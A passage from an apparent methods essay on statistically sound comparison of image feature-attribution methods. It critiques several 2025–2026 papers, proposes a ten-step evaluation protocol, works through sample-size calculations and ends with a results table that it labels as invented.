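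Kavak and Wachinger's *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026) gives much more statistical detail. It studies recent versions of Integrated Gradients that use an image generator to connect random noise to the photograph along a curved path. These methods change both the baseline and the path, so a better score doesn't show which change helped. Kavak and Wachinger therefore changed one thing at a time. They straightened the path but kept its endpoints, then swapped the baselines between photographs. They also replaced the generator with random noise and a straight line.

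For each comparison, they ran paired t-tests on every metric, dataset and network, and applied the Holm correction. They also gave an interval and an effect size for every difference. With one of the two generators, plain noise did better than the curved path in 40 of 48 tests and never did worse. With the other, plain noise did better in 23 tests and worse in 5, with no detected difference in 20.

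In their appendix, they warn that "not detected" doesn't mean equivalent, and say they count such results separately from wins. But the main text sometimes combines the two. For the second generator, they report that 35 of 48 tests favoured the straight path or found no difference from the curved one. Only 10 favoured the straight path, while 13 favoured the curved one, so one could equally say that 38 of 48 favoured the curved path or found no difference.

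The paper's overall ranking of 15 methods is based on averages. Expected Gaussian IG, which averages straight paths from 16 noise baselines, comes first on seven of nine metrics. On one of these, the pointing game, it has the best average over four dataset-network pairs (0.851) but doesn't come first on any single pair. Gaussian SPI, a related method, wins both ImageNet pairs, and other methods win the two pairs with photographs of pets. Expected Gaussian IG has the best average because it is never far behind. That consistency may be a good reason to use it, but readers can't see it from the average alone.

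| | *Learn to Rank* | Kavak and Wachinger |
|---|---|---|
| Metrics | Eight columns, plus MAS, ROAD and segmentation | Nine |
| Test images | 50,000 from ImageNet | 1,000 from ImageNet, 1,480 of pets, 1,020 of flowers |
| Networks | Two Vision Transformers, one convolutional | One convolutional, one Transformer |
| Intervals | None | For the paired differences |
| Paired tests | None | For five comparisons, not for the full ranking |
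| Correction | None | Holm, within each comparison |
| Tuning | Some settings compared on the evaluation images, no budget given for rivals | Similar numbers of steps per path, no separate tuning images described |

### What the reporting checklist leaves out

In July 2026, Sarpong and Commey proposed a ten-item checklist for papers that use attribution methods. For evaluation, they ask for at least one randomization check, using either random weights or shuffled labels (item R8), and at least one metric of faithfulness and one of stability (robustness) (item R9). They also ask for random seeds and, where feasible, variance estimates for methods that rely on sampling (item R7).

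None of the ten items requires paired differences, intervals around them, corrections for multiple tests, a justified sample size, equal tuning or reference maps, so an author could complete them all and still publish an unsound ranking. These omissions are understandable, because the checklist is mainly about stating the assumptions behind an attribution, and Sarpong and Commey present it as a proposal rather than an agreed standard.

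In their worked example for Integrated Gradients on a ResNet-50, the R9 entry gives a Max-Sensitivity of 0.18 and an insertion score of 0.74, but omits the number of images, the masking rule for insertion and the scores of any other map. Without these details, readers can't tell whether 0.74 is good. In *Learn to Rank*, the insertion score of Integrated Gradients on a single Vision Transformer ranges from 0.51 to 0.74, depending on the masking rule and the images. Their other example, for a credit-risk model, doesn't meet R9 because it gives a faithfulness metric but no stability metric.

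### A protocol in ten steps

1. State the claim and the population it covers. "A is better than B" is too vague to test. "On new photographs that this ResNet-50 classifies correctly, A has a higher average insertion score than B" is specific enough.
2. Before scoring any test images, fix the methods, the metrics and their settings, and name one main metric. Publishing this plan with a date lets readers check it.
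3. Give every method the same opportunity for tuning, on images that aren't in the test set.
4. Include reference maps: random scores as coarse as the methods' own maps, an edge detector and a central blob. For medical images, add the average annotation.
5. Save the score of every method on every image, along with the patient, the random seed and any failure to produce a map.
6. Choose the test to fit the claim and the unit of analysis.
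7. Report each difference with its confidence interval and the win rate.
8. Show every metric separately before combining any of them. If there is a composite, give its weights and show whether the order changes when one metric is left out.
9. Repeat the main comparison with another masking rule and, if possible, another network. Report the result even if the order reverses.
10. Release the code and the per-image scores. Two methods, five metrics and 800 images produce only 8,000 numbers.

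Tuning on separate images matters because the best-scoring of many settings usually owes part of its score to chance. Suppose a researcher tries 20 equally good settings of a new method on the test images, and each setting's average difference from a rival has a standard error of 0.007. If the errors are independent, the best setting will look about 0.013 better than it is. Scores on the same images are usually correlated, which makes the bias smaller, but the bias still favours the method with more attempts. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) describes a family of methods with many adjustable settings, including a "temperature" that controls how strongly the map concentrates on the main routes through the network. It reports results for the selected configurations on a test split of 565 images. A paper like this should also state how many configurations were tried for each rival.

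Repeated runs on one image don't count as new images. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) handles this well for LIME and KernelSHAP on tabular data, where both methods give slightly different results on each run. Its paired tests use the median of each case's runs, and its bootstrap resamples whole cases. The same approach works for images.

The usual analyses for step 6 are:

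| Claim | Unit of analysis | Analysis |
|---|---|---|
| A has a higher average score on new images | Image | Paired t-test |
| A wins on more than half of new images | Image | Sign test |
| A has a higher average score on new patients | Patient | Bootstrap that resamples patients |
| A has a higher average score on networks of this kind | Network | Paired t-test on one average per network and method |
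| Many methods differ across networks | Network | Friedman test |
| A and B don't differ by an amount that matters | Any of these | Equivalence test |

*What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026), which introduces a new attribution method, follows much of this advice. It pairs all comparisons by image and reports bootstrap intervals, effect sizes and Holm-corrected p-values. Its rule for choosing a test is less convincing. It uses the paired t-test only if the differences pass a normality test and the two methods' scores have equal variances, and the Wilcoxon test otherwise. With hundreds of images, a normality test can reject normality because of deviations too small to harm the t-test. The rule also applies the Wilcoxon test to skewed differences, for which it can give a significant result even when the means are equal. The equal-variance condition is irrelevant because a paired t-test uses only the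 differences.

Comparing two methods requires an interval for the difference between their average scores, because separate intervals for each average don't account for how the scores correlate across images. *Extremal Contours* (2025) gives separate intervals. On one localization metric, Smooth Mask scores 0.514 (0.443 to 0.585) and Integrated Gradients scores 0.423 (0.365 to 0.481). These intervals overlap, but the strength of the evidence for a difference depends on the correlation. If the two methods' scores are uncorrelated across images, the difference is about 1.9 standard errors from zero. If the correlation is 0.8, it is about 4.2, which is strong evidence of a difference. Calculating the actual correlation requires both methods' scores on each image.

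### How many images are enough?

The number of images depends on the smallest difference worth detecting, $\delta$, and on the standard deviation of the paired differences, $\sigma$. For a test at the 5% level with 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of that size, the number is

$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2 \left(\frac{\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2$$

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. A study needs 7.84 × 10² = 784 independent images to detect a mean difference of 0.02 when $\sigma$ is 0.20. Detecting a difference of 0.01 would take four times as many. With the 256 images per dataset that Gevaert and colleagues used, the chance of detecting a difference of 0.02 would be about 36%, and with LATEC's 50 it would be about 11%.

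A small pilot on the tuning images can provide an estimate of $\sigma$, which varies a lot between metrics. Kavak and Wachinger compared straight and curved paths on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. Their results for the Transformer imply a $\sigma$ of 0.060 for deletion and 0.406 for the pointing game, which scores each image either 0 or 1. Detecting a difference of 0.02 would therefore take about 71 images for deletion and 3,230 for the pointing game. The straight-path and curved-path methods are closely related, so $\sigma$ may well be larger for methods that are less similar.

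Testing more pairs also requires more images. With seven methods and a Bonferroni correction for all 21 pairs, the required number rises from 784 to about 1,500. If patients have several images each, the requirement is that number times the design effect.

For a claim about networks in general, extra images per network soon add little precision. Suppose the true difference between two methods varies from network to network with a standard deviation of 0.05, and $\sigma$ is 0.20 within each network. Testing eight networks, each on its own 100 images, gives a standard error of 0.019. Using 800 images per network lowers it only to 0.018. Testing a single network on 800 images gives a standard error of about 0.05, and the study couldn't estimate that error because one network doesn't show how much networks vary.

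### When computing is scarce

The most important steps are stating the claim, fixing the main metric in advance, saving the per-image scores, and reporting paired differences with intervals and win rates. These steps take almost no computation.

Most of the computing goes into running the network on altered images. Deletion in 100 steps takes 156,800 runs for two methods and 784 images, not counting the computing needed to make the maps. A researcher who can't run the whole protocol should first cut the number of methods, but still test an edge detector on the main metric. The edge maps themselves take almost no computing to make, and a method that can't beat them has a serious problem.

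Once there are enough images to detect a difference that matters, adding a second masking rule is a better use of computing than adding more images. Doubling the number of images narrows the confidence interval by about 29%. A second masking rule takes the same amount of computing and can show that a different method wins when the masking changes. If the claim is about networks in general, however, adding more networks should come first.

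### A model results table

The following results are invented. Methods A and B explain a ResNet-50's predictions on 800 correctly classified photographs, each from a different source. The main metric in the plan was insertion with mean masking. In the last two columns, positive differences and win rates above 50% favour A, and the brackets contain 95% confidence intervals.

| Metric | A | B | Coarse random map | Edge detector | Advantage of A | Win rate of A |
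|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion, mean masking (main) | 0.580 | 0.550 | 0.410 | 0.470 | +0.030 (0.016 to 0.044) | 56.0% (52.6% to 59.4%) |
| Insertion, blur | 0.640 | 0.630 | 0.520 | 0.560 | +0.010 (−0.002 to 0.022) | 52.0% (48.5% to 55.5%) |
| Deletion, mean masking (lower is better) | 0.150 | 0.148 | 0.260 | 0.190 | −0.002 (−0.009 to 0.005) | 49.0% (45.5% to 52.5%) |
| Pointing game (ties count as half) | 0.780 | 0.810 | 0.610 | 0.700 | −0.030 (−0.058 to −0.002) | 48.5% (47.1% to 49.9%) |
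| Insertion, mean masking, second network | 0.530 | 0.535 | 0.390 | 0.440 | −0.005 (−0.019 to 0.009) | 49.5% (46.0% to 53.0%) |

The table supports this conclusion: "On new photographs like these that the ResNet-50 classifies correctly, A's average insertion score with mean masking is about 0.03 higher than B's (95% interval 0.016 to 0.044), and A scores higher on about 56% of images. We found no clear advantage for A with a blur or on a second network, and B did better in the pointing game."
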